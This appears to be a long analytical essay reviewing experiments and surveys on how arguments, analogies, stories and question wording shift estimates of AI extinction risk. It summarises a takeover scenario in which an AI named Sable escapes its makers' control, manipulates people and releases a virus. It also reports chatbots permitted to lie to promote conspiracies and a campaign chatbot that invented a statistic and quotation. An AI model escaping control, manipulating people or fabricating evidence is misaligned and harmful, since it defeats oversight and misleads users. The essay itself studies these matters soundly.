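Adding counterarguments affected estimates more than the arguments did. In the first round, each argument was followed by a list of objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. A split that uneven between people who lowered and raised their estimates would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. When the pollsters removed the objections in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The rounds used different people at different times, so this is not a randomised comparison, but it fits Hirt and Markman's finding that explaining a second outcome removes the effect of explaining the first. A warning may raise or lower people's stated probabilities depending on what the researcher prints below it.

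The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people using AI to build catastrophic weapons. The argument most like an analogy, which compares advanced AI to the arrival of a second intelligent species, ranked near the middle. The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised the pollsters because people who warn about AI often use it. One reader pointed out that it gave 5 per cent as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Someone who had just estimated 24 per cent would have good reason to lower their estimate after reading that.

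### What the answer box does

AI Impacts collected its probabilities in three ways, with a slider, a text box or a row of buttons showing ranges such as 5–25 per cent. People changed their answers more with the slider, both up and down. Someone who believes 5 per cent throughout might leave the slider at 4 before the argument and at 7 after it, and the poll would record a 3-point increase due to the argument. Such slips tend to cancel out in the average of a large group, but they inflate the share of people who seem to have changed their minds.

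The buttons also produced much lower estimates before anyone had read an argument. Nathan Young, one of the pollsters, thinks that buttons for "under 1 per cent" and "1–5 per cent" made low answers seem more acceptable. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people gave fewer answers of exactly 0, 50 or 100 per cent when they used a line running from 0 to 100 per cent than when they used an open text box. The difference was greatest among those who were less comfortable with numbers.

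The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them examples that included the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), an essay criticising the wording of another of the institute's surveys, calculates that the two estimates for extinction from any cause differ by a factor of 750,000.

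The follow-up changed the format and also added examples of very small chances, so we can't tell from the survey which change mattered more. Either way, many respondents probably had no particular figure in mind, but thought extinction was possible and very unlikely, and expressed this with whatever numbers the question made natural. When people's beliefs are that vague, a scary article could raise their answers by several percentage points by making a larger number feel appropriate.

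An experiment that uses the same format for everyone can still detect a change, but the starting level affects what the change means. A rise of 1.3 percentage points from 24 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.07, which is negligible. The same rise from 1 per cent corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3, which would mean the reader had found the argument fairly good evidence.

### Newspaper articles and campaign videos

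Longer messages seem to produce larger changes. The Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* summarises a study that Alexia Georgiadis did for the Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns to raise public awareness of such risks. In ten surveys of 50 people each, American and Dutch participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, about five times the rise in the AI Impacts poll. Videos raised it more than articles did.

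The study had no control group and asked participants the same question before and after they read a news item about AI wiping out humanity. Some of the 6.8 points may therefore have come from answering twice, and some from politeness, since participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see.

Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports average rises of 4 to 11 points for seven more items, tested on 350 Americans in April 2023. An essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time did best. It relies heavily on comparisons, likening a fight between humanity and a superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program, or the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better, but another essay in Time was among the two weakest items, so the outlet can't be the whole explanation. The ranking is also rough,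 because each item had only 50 readers.

Larger increases in the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe did not always come with larger increases in concern. Yudkowsky's essay raised the average estimate by 11 points and concern by 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, while an Economist item raised the estimate by about 8 points and concern by 1.5. For several items, the median estimate changed much less than the average, which suggests that a few readers raised their estimates by very large amounts.

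The Observatory also asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. It counts awareness as increased if someone adds AI to the list, or moves it up, after the message. In the first study, 40 per cent of participants did so. This mostly measures attention, since anyone who has just spent ten minutes on AI extinction will have it in mind. The answers people gave before reading the message are more informative. The share who listed AI unprompted rose from 6.9 per cent in December 2022 to 12.3 per cent in April 2023, while ChatGPT was constantly in the news.

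A starting figure from 2024 may be a poor guide to what people would say now, because opinion has kept changing among at least some groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent.

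### A story against an analogy

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, compared kinds of message directly in a pilot that randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. One reported that experts were worried. Another explained how a machine might take its goals too literally, with examples such as a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. A third used an analogy, adapted from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that likened people facing superintelligent AI to a very young business owner dealing with capable adults. The last told a story of people gradually losing control.

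The story scored highest for increasing concern (an average of 1.88, against 1.24 for the explanation of literal goals), but differences that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time. Each text had only 25 readers, some of them Wilson's friends and relatives. He asked them afterwards how much their concern had changed, which people judge badly when they have forgotten their earlier view, as Thomas and colleagues' soft-drink drinkers had. Wilson had no control group and didn't ask for probabilities. The 79 per cent who said they were "more concerned" are therefore weak evidence that the texts worked, and the experiment provides very little evidence about whether stories increase concern more than analogies do.

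*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's dissertation at Oxford, compared emotional appeals in a larger study of 1,200 Americans. It reports that fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for how risky people thought AI was. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important for winning their support for it.

In their first round of focus groups in July 2026, consultants at Engagious used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details of the Hugging Face break-in became public, and the consultants replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it. Participants who heard this version found future catastrophes much more plausible.

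The new script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. In response, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and still took the threat seriously. That is mild evidence against Kelsey Piper's view that the comparison makes people dismiss the danger. But the same script introduced the break-in, so the film references could have weakened a message that would otherwise have done even better. The break-in is also real evidence, so participants had a good reason to revise their views.

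### Four essays and a placebo

*AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes a 2016 experiment that dealt with several of these problems. Scott Alexander ran it on more than 3,000 readers of his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He used the last digit of their birth dates to assign each of them one of five essays. Four argued that AI was dangerous. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and about two-thirds of participants had no idea who had written theirs.

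The main question was how concerned people were about AI risk, on a scale from 1 to 10. Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points after reading. The four essays on AI raised concern significantly more than the placebo did, but did not differ significantly from one another. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. Very few other experiments on AI warnings have followed people for that long, though only 2,347 of the original 3,627 participants came back.

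Participants also rated the likelihood of separate steps in the argument on the same scale:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| It becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| It becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A superintelligent AI turns hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| A hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

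These ratings are closer to probability judgments than ratings of concern are, but 6.4 on a ten-point scale doesn't mean 64 per cent. The essays led readers to rate several steps as slightly more likely, so the readers hadn't simply become more anxious.

One commenter objected that people who had read a placebo could tell it was one, and that the others may have raised their ratings to be polite to a writer they liked. Alexander had tried to limit this effect by asking only half the participants the questions beforehand, so the rest had no earlier answers to change. Both halves gave similar ratings afterwards. The commenter replied that politeness would raise ratings just as much without an earlier answer. Someone less popular with the participants would have to repeat the experiment to test whether politeness affected the ratings.

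The essays varied widely in style. The one from the website Wait But Why is chatty and illustrated, and includes a thought experiment in which a man from 1750 is brought to the present and might die of shock. Alexander's own essay is a list of questions and answers. Lyle Cantor's is academic in tone, about a fifth as long as the others, and uses a parable about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. One reader gave up on it because Cantor told her she would find the parable silly, and she didn't. Another reader found the fourth essay, by Michael Cohen, much better than the one from Wait But Why, but others said Cohen's repelled them.

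The experiment could have detected only a fairly large difference between essays, so it doesn't show that style is irrelevant. If answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and each essay had about 725 readers, the margin of error on the difference between two essays would be about a quarter of a point, half the size of the whole effect. One essay could have been a third more persuasive than another without the experiment detecting it. The essays also differed in length, tone and choice of argument as well as in their stories, so a strong analogy in one could have made up for a weak argument. Testing the effect of the man from 1750 would require two copies of the same essay, one with him and one without. The result is evidence against the idea that a vivid, popular treatment is several times more persuasive than a dry one, at least among people who read long blog posts for pleasure.

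### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on analogies to argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Evolution shaped people to seek out energy-rich food, and they later invented artificial sweeteners, which taste of sugar but provide almost no energy. In the same way, they argue, an AI trained to please people may end up wanting something that only resembled pleasing them during training. To explain how humanity could lose to something it doesn't understand, they describe Aztecs watching a Spanish ship arrive, unaware that its crew had weapons that could kill from a distance.

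These are good analogies by Dedre Gentner's standard because they carry over a causal relation. The sweetener comparison assumes that training an AI is similar enough to natural selection, and a critic can reply that engineers inspect and correct their systems, which evolution could not do. The Aztec comparison assumes that the AI's advantage would be as large as the Spaniards'.

The middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells a story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable and sets it to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable reasons in a form its makers can't read, copies itself out of their control, earns money, manipulates people, and eventually releases an engineered virus. The survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour until Sable no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one possible route. They argue that the outcome is easier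 to predict than the path, just as anyone can predict that a top chess program will beat them without knowing its moves. They are right that the general outcome is more probable than this particular route, but the experiments on detailed scenarios suggest that some readers will still overestimate the route's probability.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, reports the views of the audience at an event on 11 March 2026 where Soares spoke about the book at Harvard University. Soares talked for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

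Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

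Bayes' rule predicts a pattern like this, since the arguments are new evidence only to newcomers. The fall among experts comes from two people and may be due to chance.

The order of the questions could also explain part of the pattern, even if real familiarity made no difference. The researchers asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just been surprised by an argument may have decided that they hadn't known much before, while people who were unimpressed may have felt they already knew it all.

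The changes look different from the noise in the AI Impacts polls. At Harvard, 35 of the 89 people changed their answer, a similar proportion to AI Impacts' 35 per cent, but 29 went up and only 6 went down. Random slips would not be so one-sided, but social pressure would push answers up, because the audience had just spent an hour with Soares, who was arguing for a high number. There was no control group, and Soares had an obvious interest in the result, although he and Kestin acknowledge the pressure and the self-selected audience.

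Of the 129 people who answered beforehand, 40 did not complete the second survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to drop out. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the average rise for everyone who started would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The ranges also distort the result, because moving one range counts as 20 points in the middle of the scale but 10 at either end.

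The estimates also depend on an assumption in the question, that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. Someone who answered 50 per cent on that assumption, but gave it only a 40 per cent chance of being true and put the danger at 10 per cent otherwise, would have an overall estimate of 26 per cent (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10). The audience had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title, so people with estimates as low as Marta's 5 per cent were probably rare.

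The study measured the effect of the whole evening, so nobody can tell whether the sweetener example, the Aztec example, Soares's manner or Kestin's questions changed people's answers. The talk may not have mentioned Sable, since the study describes it only as a summary of the case. People also became more confident in their estimates after an hour, though specialists disagree on the question. Newcomers' confidence rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

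### Conversations with AI systems

Unlike a talk or an essay, a chatbot can respond to a person's own doubts. Researchers have tested this mostly on conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed average belief substantially in both directions. People who talked to the version promoting the theory rated it as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

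Instructing the chatbot to say only accurate things greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, and a later correction could undo the damage. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested what made the debunking version work. Belief fell by about 12 points when the chatbot supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade, and by about 9 when it announced in advance that it would try to persuade people. The effect was much weaker when the chatbot had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Content mattered more than presentation, as it did in the AI experiments on wording and pictures.

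Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of this kind on the probability of an AI catastrophe. The results would be harder to interpret than those of trials on conspiracy theories. Researchers know that most conspiracy theories are false, so they can count a fall in belief as an improvement, but they don't know whether someone's estimate of extinction has become more accurate when it falls or rises.

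*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* introduces a chatbot, built by campaigners, that answers objections to the claim that AI is likely to kill everybody. "X-risk" means existential risk, and to "pill" people is slang for converting them. The chatbot's makers judge it partly by asking users how far it changed their minds, but only some users answer, some of those already agreed with the claim, and there is no comparison group. In a comment on the piece, a member of the Existential Risk Observatory suggested testing the chatbot with the Observatory's own before-and-after survey, which would at least reach people who hadn't sought the chatbot out.

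One critic found that the chatbot had cited a 69 per cent figure and a quotation that were not in the paper it named. The makers replied that it sometimes invents details when people press it for numbers, but that most conversations are about the arguments. They added that in the same exchange it had said most researchers don't expect AI to kill everyone. Another reader asked whether the same method could convince people that vaccines are dangerous. The makers answered that the method depends on being right, though they keep the prompt private in case someone adapts it to argue for something false. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that the makers have better grounds for keeping the prompt private than for claiming that the method depends on being right.

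## Do these comparisons move experts?

AI researchers invented some of the comparisons in this debate and hear the rest from colleagues, journalists and relatives. The comparisons may sway them, even though an expert who already knows the arguments should learn almost nothing from a joke or a film. Like everyone else, experts have no record of past AI catastrophes to work from, and detailed stories swayed even Tetlock's political specialists, who knew their subject well.

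### What the famous speakers think now

Andrew Ng's argument has changed more than his conclusion. In the 2015 interview carried by Splinter, he said he saw no realistic path from the systems people were then building to dangerous ones. Two years later, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) quoted a milder version of his Mars comparison, that worrying about killer robots was "a little bit like" worrying about Mars. He also said the hype about evil AI was hiding a more serious problem, job losses.

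By October 2023, Ng was arguing that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He said he favoured "thoughtful regulation", but not rules that would stunt development.

The Mars argument depends on the danger being remote, while the argument about motives would apply however close it was. If a company warns of extinction only to hold back its rivals, its warning is no evidence either way, like that of the engineer who got the whole idea from a film. But the argument doesn't apply to warnings from people who have nothing to gain, such as Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies most modern AI. Hinton had left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers, and he publicly disputed Ng's claim.

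In May 2023, Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. The abilities of the newest language models had impressed him. His best-known comparison can't have caused this change of mind, because it came two years later. In April 2025, he likened people building AI to someone raising a cute tiger cub without being sure that it won't want to kill them when it grows up.

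Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has remained a sceptic. In May 2024, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on social media comparing urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people to urgent work in 1925 on controlling airliners that cross oceans at close to the speed of sound. He thought somebody first needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

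LeCun concedes more with this comparison than Ng does with his, because nobody has yet overcrowded Mars, but jets were carrying passengers across the Atlantic by 1958, only 33 years after LeCun's date. LeCun argues that engineers made aircraft safe gradually, while building them. The same approach would work for AI if people can survive the early failures and learn from them, which his opponents dispute.

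*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" by well-known people, with LeCun below 0.01 per cent, Hinton at 10 to 20 and Bengio at 20. The list is second-hand, and the people on it don't all mean the same thing by doom. Still, moving from LeCun's estimate to Bengio's would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2,500. Hinton and Bengio both signed the 2023 statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun has certainly heard that comparison, and it doesn't seem to have moved him.

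Several researchers gave high estimates of the risk that AI will kill everyone in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that his estimate covers the next decade and includes two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

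That same month Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). The older list already had Christiano at 46 per cent, so he may have changed his mind more about when the danger will come than about how large it is. Publicly stated estimates can also rise without any change of belief. If researchers who have privately put the risk at 10 per cent for years say so only when a colleague resigns, newspaper readers will see a sudden wave of alarm.

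### Software or species

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. He had emailed about 1,090, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software, and others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species. Experts who disagree about the risk thus tend to make different comparisons, though the survey can't show whether the comparison came before the opinion.

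Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. He did not base the clusters on probabilities. Four of the statements bear most directly on the arguments of Ng and his opponents. In the table, AGI means an AI that does science better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
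|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

So Ng's premise about timing had wide support without the joke. The second and fourth rows add up to 120 per cent, so at least roughly a fifth of these experts thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. Someone could consistently hold both views if they thought the chance was 1 per cent and heard colleagues say 50.

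Sixty-three per cent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to preserve itself and gain resources, which is the motive skluug found in Skynet. Experts who knew the safety literature better were less inclined to see AI as a mere tool. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

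Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research, and that cartoonish versions of the risk, such as the Terminator, may contribute because they are what experts mostly hear. He didn't test whether the cartoonish versions contribute. There is some support for the link between scepticism and not knowing the research, but only about 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and they probably included most of the safety researchers, who had chosen their careers because they were worried.

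Field then ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each person one of four short readings. One was by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and another came from Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which had alarmed nanotechnologists. The third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid, emotional scenario set in the near future. The fourth was an ordinary WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction.

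Concern rose slightly after the readings, but too little to distinguish from chance. Field takes the similar responses to such different texts as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews. The experiment was too small to support that, since only 87 people got that far, about 22 per reading. With answers this spread out, the margin of error on the difference between two groups' averages would be about 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers would narrow that margin, but probably not enough to detect the modest effects that Scott Alexander's essays had on his readers.

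The written comments are more informative about how experts resist. One reader complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extending trends on a graph, arguing that the same logic would eventually give computer chips transistors smaller than the Planck length, far below the scale at which current physics works. This is a rebuttal analogy, like John Cook's cartoon about the sun, but it doesn't show that the AI trend will stop before it matters.

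### Readings that researchers like

Gates and Burns, in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, describe a pilot in which about 28 randomly selected machine-learning researchers read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each one on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. Jacob Steinhardt's essays on how AI systems change as they grow came first. Joe Carlsmith's talk on AI that seeks power came last, just behind an essay by Ajeya Cotra. Many people who already worried about AI admired both the talk and Cotra's essay, and Noah Wilson later adapted her business-owner analogy for his pilot. The researchers commonly objected to philosophical approaches and speculation, and asked for empirical evidence.

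None of the eight pieces was fiction, so the pilot can't show whether fiction does worse than philosophy with this audience. It also can't show that the analogy hurt Cotra's essay. The two lowest-rated pieces were probably the most direct about extinction, as a commenter pointed out, and a researcher who thinks extinction unlikely will agree less with an essay that argues for it, however it is written. Everyone also knew who had written each piece and read them in the same suggested order, with Gates's own talk second.

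The pilot measured liking and agreement, but participants gave no probability estimates before or after reading. A gentle essay could be popular because readers can accept it without changing their views much.

### The same question in several wordings

The largest body of data on what AI researchers believe comes from surveys by AI Impacts. In October 2023 it asked 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues for their views on the future of the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that each respondent received one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

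| Cause named in the question | Median answer | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Any catastrophe that fits the second question also fits the first, so the second cannot be more probable, yet its median was twice as high. Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman's students judged a flood more likely when the description included an earthquake that caused it. But the medians exaggerate the difference, because most people answer in round numbers. The shares giving at least 10 per cent differ by only 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 5. The third question is also narrower than the first, and its answers were lower, as they should be.

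In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the survey, said it emphasised extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. If the result of the flood experiment applies here, though, naming a mechanism might have raised respondents' estimates.

Wording had much more effect on when researchers expected powerful AI. Some named the year by which AI had a 50 per cent chance of beating people at every task, and others gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group's answers implied that this was 17 years away, and the second group's implied 34. When the question was about every *occupation* instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. The experts probably don't hold precise beliefs about dates, since a change in wording moved their forecast by 69 years.

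Wording changed AI researchers' extinction estimates in the AI Impacts survey far less than it changed those of the college graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers' answers may have varied less because they understand numbers better, but AI Impacts also did not show them examples of very small odds. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but note that those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes.

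Critics have suspected that worried people were more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the figure. It also suggests that many researchers arrived at 5 per cent without much exposure to the arguments. They may have relied on a vague sense that the danger was possible, or on well-known stories. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results.

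In the AI Impacts survey, 55 per cent of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI came almost entirely or to a large extent from misunderstanding the research. A film reference may therefore lower a researcher's opinion of the speaker. But when the survey presented Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54 per cent called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, which is close to Ng's position.

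### Months of argument

Single readings and survey questions are brief, but the Forecasting Research Institute has twice given people with opposing views on AI risk weeks or months to persuade each other.

In the summer and autumn of 2022 the institute ran a tournament that rewarded good arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or disease. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For extinction caused by AI, the AI specialists' median was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's forecasts much in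 four months of discussion.

They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, since disagreement with an equally well-informed person is itself evidence. They think it less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, which is safer when the answer won't arrive for decades. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

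A kinder explanation for part of this is that people who have already weighed the analogy with a second species learn nothing new from hearing it again. The ten self-described experts at Soares's Harvard event hardly changed their estimates either. Familiarity can't explain all of it, because many superforecasters had not specialised in AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall.

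The 2023 project with sceptics and worried participants was smaller and more intensive. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and the worried group 31, and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The slight shift in each group's median corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for the sceptics and about 0.75 for the worried group.

Some of that movement had nothing to do with the discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. By drawing similar attention, a frightening comparison could raise the public's estimates and give experts a sound reason to lower theirs.

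The sceptics said that theoretical arguments did not usually persuade them but demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. To show how much a good test might matter, the institute describes a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and would raise that to about 3.4 per cent if the test came out badly, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. On that evidence, an announcement like Hubinger's should influence other experts more than another comparison with nuclear weapons would, at least if they trust his judgment.

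Scholars with rival theories often fail to agree when they work together, so the AI forecasters were not unusually stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

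Tetlock, who worked on both forecasting projects, had found the opposite problem in his scenario exercises. The results may differ because in the tournament an opponent was ready to object to each story, as one would expect from Hirt and Markman's work on explaining two outcomes. But the groups and questions were also very different, so this explanation is a guess.

### *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the AI scenario *AI 2027*, but he gave no estimate of how likely it was, before or after reading it. Nobody seems to have published a study that asked readers of *AI 2027* for their probabilities before and after. Field's experiment comes closest, because Aschenbrenner's text also describes rapid progress in the near future, but only about 22 people read it, so the survey could have missed a fairly large effect.

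The forecasts of the scenario's team moved in both directions after it came out in April 2025. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic came to expect AGI later over the rest of that year, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again in 2026. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly shorter timelines, a better model and more evidence. The model uses METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete.

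Other forecasters moved the same way at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found that only one of the named forecasters it followed expected AGI sooner at the end of 2025 than at the start, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If *AI 2027* had been the main influence, their forecasts should have shifted toward earlier dates during 2025, when it was being widely read. A common cause such as the pace of AI progress fits better. However, most of these forecasters already knew the scenario's arguments, and they were forecasting when AGI would arrive, not whether it would kill anybody.

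### Separating progress from persuasion

A forecaster's overall estimate can double for different reasons, and asking for the parts of the estimate helps to identify them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel surveyed in May and June estimated the chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median expert's estimate was 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

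Priya, an imaginary engineer, accepts both figures. To keep the sums short, she treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if slow | Catastrophe if rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| After a year of startling new models | 75% | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| After reading a gripping story of AI takeover | 25% | 4% | 20% | 8% |

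A survey that collected only the last column would record the same change in both cases. In the first, Priya has learned something about AI's speed but kept her view of how dangerous it is at each speed. In the second, she has changed her view of that danger, and should be able to say which step in the story she had overlooked.

The division isn't always this clean. *AI 2027* is largely a story about rapid progress, so it could also raise the chance Priya gives to that. News about AI, such as a report of a break-in by an escaped model, can also change her estimates of the danger. A randomised experiment separates the effect of reading *AI 2027* from the effect of the news, because the news reaches both groups equally.

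Without an experiment, the best clue is how survey answers changed over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The researchers' combined forecast for when AI would have an even chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Yet the median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This is some evidence that a year of prominent public warnings did not change the typical researcher's estimate of that risk, although a median can stay at a round number while many individual answers change.

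Surveying the same people twice is better still, because a new sample can differ from the old one. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, repeating a question from nine months earlier. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the scale they used, which is made of comparisons, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

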